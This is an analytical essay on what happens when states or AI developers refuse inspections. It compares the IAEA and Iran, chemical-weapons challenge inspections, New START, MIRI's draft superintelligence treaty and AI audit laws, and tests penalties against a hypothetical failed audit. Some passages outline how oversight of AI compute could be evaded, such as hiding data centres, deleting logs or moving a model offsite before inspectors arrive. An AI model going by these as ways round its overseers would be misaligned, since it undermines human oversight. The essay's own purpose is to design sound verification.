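After the United States joined the attacks, Iran's parliament passed a law restricting inspections. The government now decides on each IAEA request only after coordinating with the Supreme National Security Council, according to an Iranian spokesman in ABNA's *Grossi*. But Iran and the IAEA agreed on practical arrangements in September 2025, and inspectors later returned to several undamaged facilities, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*.

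Iran kept the damaged sites closed to inspectors even after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025. The three countries had offered to hold off if Iran restored inspectors' access and met other conditions. Inspectors had last located 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% at the sites, which could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

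A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September, but that month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November the agency asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in and acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation.

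On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. He also suggested that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. A few days earlier, a foreign ministry spokesman had insisted that Iran was still meeting its obligations.

Gharibabadi's suspicion has some basis, because an inspector's description of a collapsed tunnel could help someone plan the next strike. But that risk is a better reason to limit what inspectors record about the damage than to stop them accounting for the uranium altogether. If Iran can move the uranium safely, it could bring it to an undamaged building for inspectors to measure. The demand for a definitive end to the war is harder to meet with managed access, because nobody can say when that end will come.

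The IAEA now can't rule out that Iran has diverted material, but Libnanews points out that this isn't evidence of diversion. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that it had seen no work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. Satellites can help establish that, but they are much less useful for finding any uranium containers moved underground.

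### How a chemical challenge inspection works

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member state can demand that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry out a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The accused state has no right to refuse, but it has several days to negotiate over access.

The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection. This takes a three-quarters majority, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, so at least 31 members would have to vote against the inspection. They can do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes, so an accused state can't block the inspection by itself.

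The OPCW must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. Suppose the notice arrives at noon on a Monday and the team lands at midnight:

- The state can propose a different boundary for the site and spend up to 72 hours negotiating over it.
- It must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival, which here means by noon on Saturday.
- The inspection can then last 84 hours, until midnight on Tuesday, unless the state agrees to more time.

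While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and check any vehicles except private cars that leave the site. This makes it harder to smuggle out large equipment, but the state still has almost five days to clean up.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present, or ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in some other way. It can't use these protections to hide a violation.

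The same approach underlies the security protocols in US audit laws. Inspectors could hardly work with an AI developer's computers logged off, but the limit on chemical analysis would suit AI inspections better. Inspectors might use software that shows only whether a training run had exceeded the legal limit, without revealing the data or the code.

If a state kept inspectors out, the OPCW's Council could ask it to correct the problem. If the state didn't, the Council could inform the other members and recommend action to the full conference of member states. In particularly grave and urgent cases, the Council would take the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

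### Why no state has requested one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even over Syria, where a gas attack on the rebel-held town of Douma killed about 43 people and injured more than 500 on 7 April 2018. A student law note, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), described such a request as "uncharted territory".

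Governments rarely explain why they didn't request an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because a guilty state used its five days to hide the evidence, that state can claim they cleared it. The accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. And the first request will look more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

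States also had less confrontational options. They could ask each other for clarification, and the OPCW had already set up a fact-finding mission in Syria. That mission was delayed too. Its inspectors reached Damascus a week after the Douma attack but didn't visit the first site until 21 April, after gunfire during a security visit.

The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, though that effect would be very hard to detect. No state has tested the procedure in earnest, so anyone who copies it does so without knowing whether a state would obey the 108-hour deadline.

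### New START: how a pause became a refusal

The New START treaty limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year in the other's territory. Inspectors counted warheads on missiles, for example, and checked that the other side had converted or destroyed weapons it claimed to have removed.

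In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused New START inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Neither was at fault, and they continued to exchange data. But the pause had no fixed end date, and they still hadn't resumed inspections when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

The United States wanted to restart inspections that summer. On 8 August Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its sites subject to inspection, citing a treaty provision for exceptional cases. It complained that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace prevented its own inspectors from reaching the United States on equal terms. American officials replied that nothing was stopping the Russian inspectors. The two sides could have tested these claims by arranging a trip.

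They had planned to discuss it in Cairo in late November, in the commission the treaty had set up for such problems. Russia postponed the meeting the day before it was due to start. On 31 January 2023, almost three years after the pause began, the US State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to meet in the commission.

Three weeks after the finding, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. By June, the United States had revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped sharing some data. No further inspections took place before the treaty expired in February 2026.

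It is hard to say exactly when the postponement became a refusal, but August 2022 is the best candidate, because the original reason for the pause had largely gone and Russia had replaced the pause with an open-ended exemption. The two governments could have made this clearer in 2020 by agreeing on a date when the pause would end unless both renewed it.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

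Several researchers have modelled draft AI agreements on these treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed draft comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

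The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Illinois audit law. Each country must move its clusters of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit if they have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A new international technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors can withhold it. The country must also give the technical body all the training code and data, and the body can deny the run if it doesn't get enough access to the data. Refusing access would therefore hold up the developer's own work, as under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but before training rather than before release.

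For suspected secret sites, the draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, with important changes.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it | Goes ahead only if every Council member agrees |
| Deadline for the decision | 12 hours | None |
| Does the accused state vote? | No | Yes, if it is on the Council |
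| Deadline for access | 108 hours after the team reaches the country | 24 hours after the Council calls for the inspection |
| Checks on people leaving the site | No | Yes |
| Annual limit | None | 20 inspections in each country |

Even 24 hours may be far too long for AI, since a developer can delete logs within minutes. Guards at the gate could stop a truck carrying chips or search an engineer for a hard drive, but they couldn't stop the operator from sending the model elsewhere over the internet. The article on challenge inspections has no rule on freezing records or monitoring the site's network connection while inspectors travel there.

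Both the inspected state and the requesting state must also approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body keep lists of approved people, which should prevent long arguments over names. A state that had approved very few people could still cause delays if those people were busy or ill.

### What a refusal would lead to under the draft

If the United States and China agreed to inspect a warehouse in a third country and that country kept the inspectors out, it would clearly break its duty under the draft to give access within 24 hours. The draft has no separate clause on refusal.

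The dispute procedure begins with a formal expression of concern about a country. That country must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If this doesn't settle the matter, the Council can find a violation. It can then require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities.

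Countries can also take protective actions without the Council's approval if they have credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of specified articles of the agreement. The article on challenge inspections isn't one of them, so a refusal alone shouldn't justify an attack. But the Council can call for a challenge inspection only if it already has credible information about dangerous AI activities. By the time a country refuses, its accusers may think they have enough evidence to act without seeing the site. Outside emergencies, countries should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

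This gap is dangerous. A country might refuse because the warehouse contains military equipment unrelated to AI, and its accusers might read the refusal as a confession. The draft would be safer with a rule that a refusal isn't in itself evidence of superintelligence development, and a short deadline for the country to offer another way to answer the question.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for protective actions, but caution that precedents don't prove a measure will work. The aftermath supports their caution. The strikes did heavy damage, and Grossi's remarks suggest that Iran hasn't tried to repair it, but the IAEA lost track of a large stock of uranium it had previously been able to measure. Strikes on a data centre could similarly leave inspectors unsure how many chips survived and where they went.

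A country could also try to leave the agreement, as North Korea left the NPT. The NPT requires three months' notice, while the draft requires 12 months. During that year, the country must hand over its AI chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. After it leaves, others can still take protective actions against it. Scher and colleagues recognise that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's weapons programme, and suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. A country leaving in bad faith might ignore the handover requirement, but switches installed beforehand wouldn't depend on its cooperation.

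### The Council members' vetoes

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, and either could veto a challenge inspection or block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. The Council would therefore be least able to act against the two countries most capable of building superintelligence. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, for example, China could veto the inspection and would not have to turn inspectors away.

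Scher and colleagues justify the arrangement by arguing that the agreement can't work unless both countries join, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly. Besides relying on the Council, each country would use its own intelligence services to check on the other, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Both countries would have inspectors at declared sites, and either country could refuse to approve a training run there.

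This works well for declared sites but less well for secret ones. American intelligence might detect a suspicious building in China, but if China vetoed the inspection, the United States would have to either tolerate its doubts or act alone.

The chemical weapons rule of excluding the accused state from the vote wouldn't work in a Council of two, since only the accuser would be left to vote. The Council would need more members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of earlier security agreements, suggests combining global representation with permanent seats or extra voting power for the leading AI countries. These countries could keep their vetoes over changes to the rules but lose them over inspections of their own territory. It is doubtful that Washington or Beijing would sign such an agreement, particularly as both already hold and use vetoes in the UN Security Council.

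### Espionage, and checks that need no permission

Governments will worry that inspectors are spies, as Iran's complaint about American weapons shows. A data centre may hold military secrets, private messages and the weights of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider this a smaller risk than an uncontrolled race.

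Under their draft, inspectors can't remove data or storage devices from a training site, and supervised access to training data is logged. After a challenge inspection, they can pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. However, the technical body can also demand copies of a model during and after training, so it would attract spies for the same reason as a government store of weights under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Countries won't get access to models they didn't train without the owner's permission, yet the body must give the United States and China all its information relevant to compliance. The negotiators would need to state clearly that this doesn't include the weights.

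Nuclear inspectors have long worked under suspicion. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes inspections that combine protections against espionage with simple methods such as counting, looking and measuring with a tape. Counting warheads reveals little about how they work. An inspector could likewise count chips and check their serial numbers without learning much about the software, but this wouldn't show whether anyone had used the chips for an illegal training run.

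Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could have enough access to rule out a prohibited run but not enough to see exactly what tasks the chips are performing. This would probably require chips that keep reliable records of their activity. Many chips already in use lack such features, so countries would have to modify them or phase them out.

The paper describes ten ways to verify an AI agreement, including inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. It notes that all three kinds of inspection may depend on permission from the country under suspicion. It mentions challenge inspections at short notice but sets no deadlines. It leaves disputes and penalties to future research, advising only that the response should fit the violation. A small case of chip smuggling, for instance, would deserve a milder response than an illegal training run.

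Five of the other methods need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Governments can use satellite and thermal images, monitor electricity use, study customs records, follow large payments and encourage insiders to come forward. These methods are useful after a refusal because they can show whether a site that inspectors couldn't enter looks like a data centre. For example, an owner's claim that a building is a storage warehouse won't be convincing if it uses as much electricity as a small city.

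A determined country could hide a data centre underground, disguise it as part of a power station or pump its heat into a lake. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips, but that finding sites with the equivalent of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Even for a large site, satellite images can't show what is running on the chips. If a government refused inspectors, other countries could therefore be fairly sure that it had a data centre but unable to tell whether the site was serving an old chatbot or training a prohibited model.

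## One failed visit under each regime

The regimes are easiest to compare by applying each to the same failed visit. Suppose an outside auditor is due at an AI developer on 1 March. Three days beforehand, the developer asks to move the visit to 15 March because it is launching a new model on 10 March and its safety staff are busy. Shortly before the 15th, it asks for 1 April because the engineer who runs its test systems is ill. On 1 April, it hands the auditor redacted records and refuses entry to its data centre, saying a visitor could learn enough to help someone steal the model weights.

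In this scenario, the auditor is a Commission official, a licensed verifier or a drug inspector, depending on the regime, and the American bills have become law as introduced. Nobody outside the company knows whether its security concern is sincere.

### The two postponements in March

In Illinois, the developer faces no penalty in March because the audit law sets no date for the visit. The delay at most breaches the developer's contract with the auditor. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement, could complain about either postponement but couldn't penalise it.

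Because the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "timely" access, a court might date the violation from 1 March, 15 March or 1 April, and the total penalty would depend on which date it chose. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives also requires the developer to publish a report with each new frontier model that says how much a third party took part in assessing it. A knowingly false statement in the report would be a violation. Customers could find out on launch day, 10 March, that no outsider had tested the model, though the report wouldn't have to explain why.

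In the EU, the Commission's access decision would set 1 March as the deadline. The developer requested an extension before the deadline, but the Commission would probably refuse because the extension would put the test after the launch. The developer would be in breach from 2 March.

Illness is a better reason for a failed visit than a launch is, provided nobody else can do the work. A large developer would find that hard to show. Anthropic, for example, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

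Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the developer couldn't lawfully launch on 10 March while keeping the testers waiting. The ban also covers open-source releases, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, so the developer couldn't avoid it by releasing the model that way.

If South Korean officials had grounds to visit at all, they would have seven days to decide on each request to postpone. A natural disaster can justify postponement, but a product launch probably can't. Illness may be among the other reasons set by decree.

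The older regimes vary just as much:

- EU competition inspectors don't make appointments. They would simply have arrived on 1 March, and a company that told them to come back in two weeks would have refused the inspection that day.
- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if inspectors landed at midnight at the start of 1 March, the state would have to let them in by noon on 5 March. Neither excuse would extend the deadline.
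- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might accept the illness, but probably not the launch. It can excuse a factory that wants inspectors to come on a day when they can watch production, whereas this developer wants them to come after the product is on sale.
- A private certifier would look only at the date. If the annual audit had to take place by 20 March, the move to 15 March would be harmless, but the move to 1 April would lead to suspension of the certificate on about 20 March.
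- The US stock-listing rule counts whole years, so a delay of one month wouldn't matter.

### The redactions and the data centre on 1 April

The redactions are easier to judge than the refusal of entry. The FRONTIER Act gives the verifier a right to unredacted materials, so the developer would clearly be in violation. Illinois expressly entitles the auditor to unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. For other records, the auditor would have to argue that the redacted passages were "reasonably necessary" for the audit.

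In the EU, the developer would have been wrong to redact the document it gave the European Commission, which expects the full version. Redaction mainly protects secrets when other people see the file. Once proceedings for a fine have begun, the Commission can ask the company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a separate redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential.

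Article 92 of the EU AI Act doesn't appear to include entry to premises, so the developer could keep officials out of the data centre as long as it gave them the remote access they had ordered. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act mentions data centres, but the FRONTIER Act gives the verifier a right of access to "systems", and a complete ban on entry would be hard to defend as a "narrowly tailored" security measure if the verifier needed to see the hardware. An American employer could lawfully turn away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant.

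The next steps would take anything from a day to more than two years.

In the EU, if the Commission sent its preliminary findings on 2 April, the developer would have at least 21 days to reply, counted from the next working day. The Commission therefore couldn't impose a fine before the last week of April. Companies that build products on the model can lodge complaints. If a company's complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission would have to offer that company a hearing before closing the case.

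A FRONTIER Act verifier could report the missing access on 2 April and recommend full access as a correction to the developer's risk monitoring. The developer would then have until 16 April to describe how it would respond, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on the response. The developer would have to send the government a report including that opinion by 2 May. These deadlines would give the dispute a timetable that the word "timely" doesn't provide, although the developer could contest whether access counts as a corrective action.

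The Illinois auditor would finish its report on whatever it had seen. If it delivered the report on 1 June, the developer would have until 1 July to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

A drug factory's products would count as adulterated from 1 April. If the FDA moved as quickly as it did against Divi's Laboratories, it would block them at the border in mid-July. A workplace inspector would report the refusal immediately and, at the pace of the Martin Foundry case, return with a warrant on 12 April. EU competition inspectors could call the police on 1 March, but even if the case moved as fast as the quickest of the three described earlier, a fine would probably not come until June of the following year.

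The certificate would stay suspended after 1 April unless the certifier could complete a proper audit despite the restrictions. If the suspension continued, the certifier would normally withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope by about 20 September. South Korea's ministry could order the developer to correct a breach, but apparently couldn't fine it for refusing entry.

| Regime | Notice | Postponement | Accepted reasons | Who must be told | Interim suspension | Final sanction |
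|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Decision with a time limit | If the Commission extends the limit | None listed; case by case | No duty to tell the public | Needs urgency and a risk of serious damage | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois audit law | Silent | Silent | Silent on delay; security justifies conditions | No separate notice of refusal | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
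| FRONTIER Act verifier (proposed) | On request | Silent beyond "timely" | None listed; narrow limits for secrets | Government, in the next report | Only for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day; court order |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (proposed) | On request | Holds up the launch | Unclear | Unclear | No release without compliance | At least $1 million a day |
| South Korea | Usually seven days | Ministry decides within seven days | Natural disaster; others set by decree | No apparent duty to tell the public | None for refusal alone | Apparently none for refusal alone |
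| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Nobody by law | None | None |
| US drug factories | Often none in the US; up to 12 weeks abroad | If reasonable | Reasonable explanations, such as translation | No separate notice by the factory | Sale unlawful from the refusal | Import block, seizure or prosecution |
| US workplaces | Usually none | Until there is a warrant | None needed | The inspector tells the area director | None | Contempt penalties for defying a warrant |
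| EU competition law | None for surprise visits | A short wait for lawyers | None listed | The public, once there is a fine | None | Up to 1% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Agreed dates | Until the audit deadline | Exceptional emergencies | Anyone who asks the certifier | Certificate only | Withdrawal or reduced scope |
| US stock listing | Set by the audit regulator | Within the year | None; fault doesn't matter | Regulator names the companies | None before the ban | Trading ban after two missed years |
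| Chemical weapons challenge | At least 12 hours | Up to 108 hours after arrival | None for refusal; limits for secrets | Executive Council | None | Referral to member states or the UN |

### What the penalties would cost a developer

Anthropic published the most useful recent figures in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts its revenue for the three months to 30 September 2026 at $17 billion. Financial Express gives the more exact figure of $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. Quarterly accounts in an American prospectus are normally unaudited, but the company is legally responsible for them.

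OpenAI's revenue figures are less reliable, so the calculations below use Anthropic's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) cites unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, which would be about $137 million a day. The $50 billion is an unaudited run rate that combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. Earlier press reports had put it at $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) relays one explanation for the difference, that the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships.

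A penalty of $1 million a day would equal about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, or eight minutes' worth. Over the 31 days of March, it would total $31 million, against revenue of $5.7 billion. The Illinois maximum for a repeat violation is a single $3 million penalty, which equals about 23 minutes' revenue and doesn't grow with the length of the delay.

For a fast-growing developer, the maximum EU fine for a refusal depends heavily on timing. The 3% applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, which probably means the year before the Commission's decision. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), so a fine in December 2026 could reach about $138 million, or 18 hours' revenue at the latest rate. In January 2027, the maximum would be at least seven times as high, because Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in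 the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is almost $1 billion.

But comparing fines with total revenue makes them look too weak, because the developer would have earned most of that revenue anyway. It is fairer to compare them with what the developer gains from the delay. Suppose that letting the auditor in on 1 March would have pushed the launch from 10 to 22 March, and that the new model adds 5% to revenue. Postponing the visit then gains the developer about $111 million in sales. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, Nolan reports, so the profit on those sales might be only about $17 million, well below the $31 million in daily penalties. The new model would have to add more than 9% to revenue for the delay to be profitable.

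Extra sales may be more profitable than average sales, and the developer may care more about losing customers to a rival than about a month's profit. A court could also impose much less than the maximum. On these assumptions, a penalty of $1 million a day is a borderline deterrent, and a single $3 million penalty is too small to change the developer's decision.

Biometric Update judged the Hawley-Blumenthal penalty "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". That was more plausible in 2025, when $1 million was about 8% of Anthropic's average daily revenue. The bill sets $1 million a day as a minimum, so a court could impose more. A daily penalty would remain a stronger deterrent if the legislature set it as a percentage of current revenue.

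### The case for automatic suspension

A legislature could instead suspend a product automatically when its developer refuses an inspection. The best argument for this is that it removes the gain from delay. If the developer can't sell the new model until the auditor has finished, it has no reason to use the launch as an excuse to postpone. The cost of the suspension also grows with the business, without any change to the law. Halting all of Anthropic's sales would cost about $12.6 million a day at its average 2025 rate and about $184 million a day at its latest rate.

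An automatic rule also doesn't require proof of danger, which the government may be unable to get without the inspection. A developer that has found something alarming in its own tests has the most to hide, and under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers it could benefit from the lack of outside evidence. The rule would also spare officials from deciding whether to confront a company that the government favours or depends on.

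### The case against it

The developer's security concern may be justified. The auditor might have an infected laptop, or lack clearance for a building that also holds military data. A company facing the immediate loss of its main product might let the auditor in anyway, risking a theft of its model weights that, unlike a suspension of sales, couldn't be reversed.

The suspension would also hurt customers. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic over the previous 12 months, according to Financial Express. If the suspension covered every model, a dispute over access to one building could cut off a service that a hospital or software company relied on. The FDA exempts some drugs from import blocks for a similar reason.

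A mechanical rule could also penalise the developer for the inspector's mistakes. If the auditor missed the 15 March appointment because of a visa problem, a rule based only on whether the inspection had happened would still suspend the model. The stock-listing law allows this unfairness in order to put pressure on foreign governments, but there is little reason to allow it when the regulator sends the inspector.

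A severe penalty might even make refusals harder to detect. An auditor that hopes to keep its client will be less willing to report that it didn't see the training logs if doing so would immediately stop the client's sales.

These objections are strongest against an immediate suspension of everything the developer sells, and weaker against a limited suspension after someone independent has looked at the dispute.

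### Research on graduated enforcement

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, makes the best-known argument for increasing penalties in stages. They recommend that regulators normally start with persuasion and, if the company doesn't cooperate, move to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally suspending or revoking its licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator should ease off. They argue that severe penalties make persuasion more effective, but that a regulator with only a severe penalty will rarely be able to use it.

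By this standard, Illinois lacks adequate sanctions to escalate to, because a developer can pay the penalty and carry on. The FRONTIER Act provides for daily fines and court orders, but it doesn't allow suspending a model for refusal alone. Rep. Trahan's November revisions might partly fill this gap.

Small fines can also backfire. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Some of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra time. The result may not carry over to AI companies, which have lawyers and regulators to consider. Still, a developer could easily treat a single $3 million penalty as the price of launching without interruption.

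Graduated enforcement also takes time and works best when the regulator and the company deal with each other often. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that moving up one step at a time may be unsuitable for potentially catastrophic risks, and a regulator may have to start with a stronger response. In the invented case, a warning on 1 March would come before the launch but a second on 15 March would be too late, so the stages would have to be days apart. An annual audit also gives the developer few chances to show that it has changed its behaviour.

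### Remedies tested on the same dates

A short cure period would give the developer a final chance to comply before any suspension. If it received a formal notice on 1 April, it could have until 8 April to provide the unredacted records, perhaps in a secure reading room. A week would also have been useful in March, because a notice on 1 March would have given the developer until 8 March to open its systems, two days before the launch. The law should allow only one cure period for each inspection, because a developer could otherwise use a series of them to postpone the visit for a month.

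Managed access could settle many disputes about the data centre, but the auditor would first have to say what it wanted to find out there. The auditor may not need to enter the building to test the model. It could check the hardware against the company's declarations by counting chips and reading serial numbers with an escort and without a phone. If the developer rejected every such arrangement, its security explanation would become less convincing. Managed access doesn't help much when the company and the auditor disagree about whether the restrictions would ruin the test.

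A neutral person or panel could decide that question within days. They would need to determine whether the auditor had asked for something necessary, whether the developer's conditions still allowed a useful test, and who had caused the failure. If the developer hadn't complied by 8 April, the panel could rule by 13 April. The FRONTIER Act already lets an official review disputed redactions in published reports, but the official has 30 days to decide, so a request on 1 April might not get an answer until 1 May.

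The panel would keep a developer from being suspended over an auditor's mistake or a genuine security problem. In the United States, it would also help a government inspection law meet the constitutional requirement for a neutral review before any penalty. It would be hard to find members who understand frontier models, have the necessary clearance and don't work for a developer or an auditor. A standing panel with agreed members would be much quicker than choosing someone after each refusal.

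Limiting the suspension to new releases would protect most customers, who could keep using the older models. The suspension should cover any model released after 1 March, the original inspection date. The developer launched its model on 10 March, so a ban covering only releases after 1 April would leave that model on sale and reward the delay. Customers who had switched to it would have to switch back, which would be inconvenient but usually possible after only a few weeks of use.

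It would be better to prevent the problem in March. A developer could postpone an inspection because of a launch, but would have to postpone the launch too. If the illness was genuine, the launch would wait until the engineer recovered or a colleague could run the systems. The regulator would also need a deadline, such as three weeks from the day the developer gave full access.

With these limits, there is a good case for automatic suspension. The developer would get a week to comply and a quick ruling on its security concerns. If it still refused, the suspension would block the new model's release without proof that the model was dangerous. The company could still use an untested model internally to write code or train its successor, so a regulator would need a separate power to restrict internal use.
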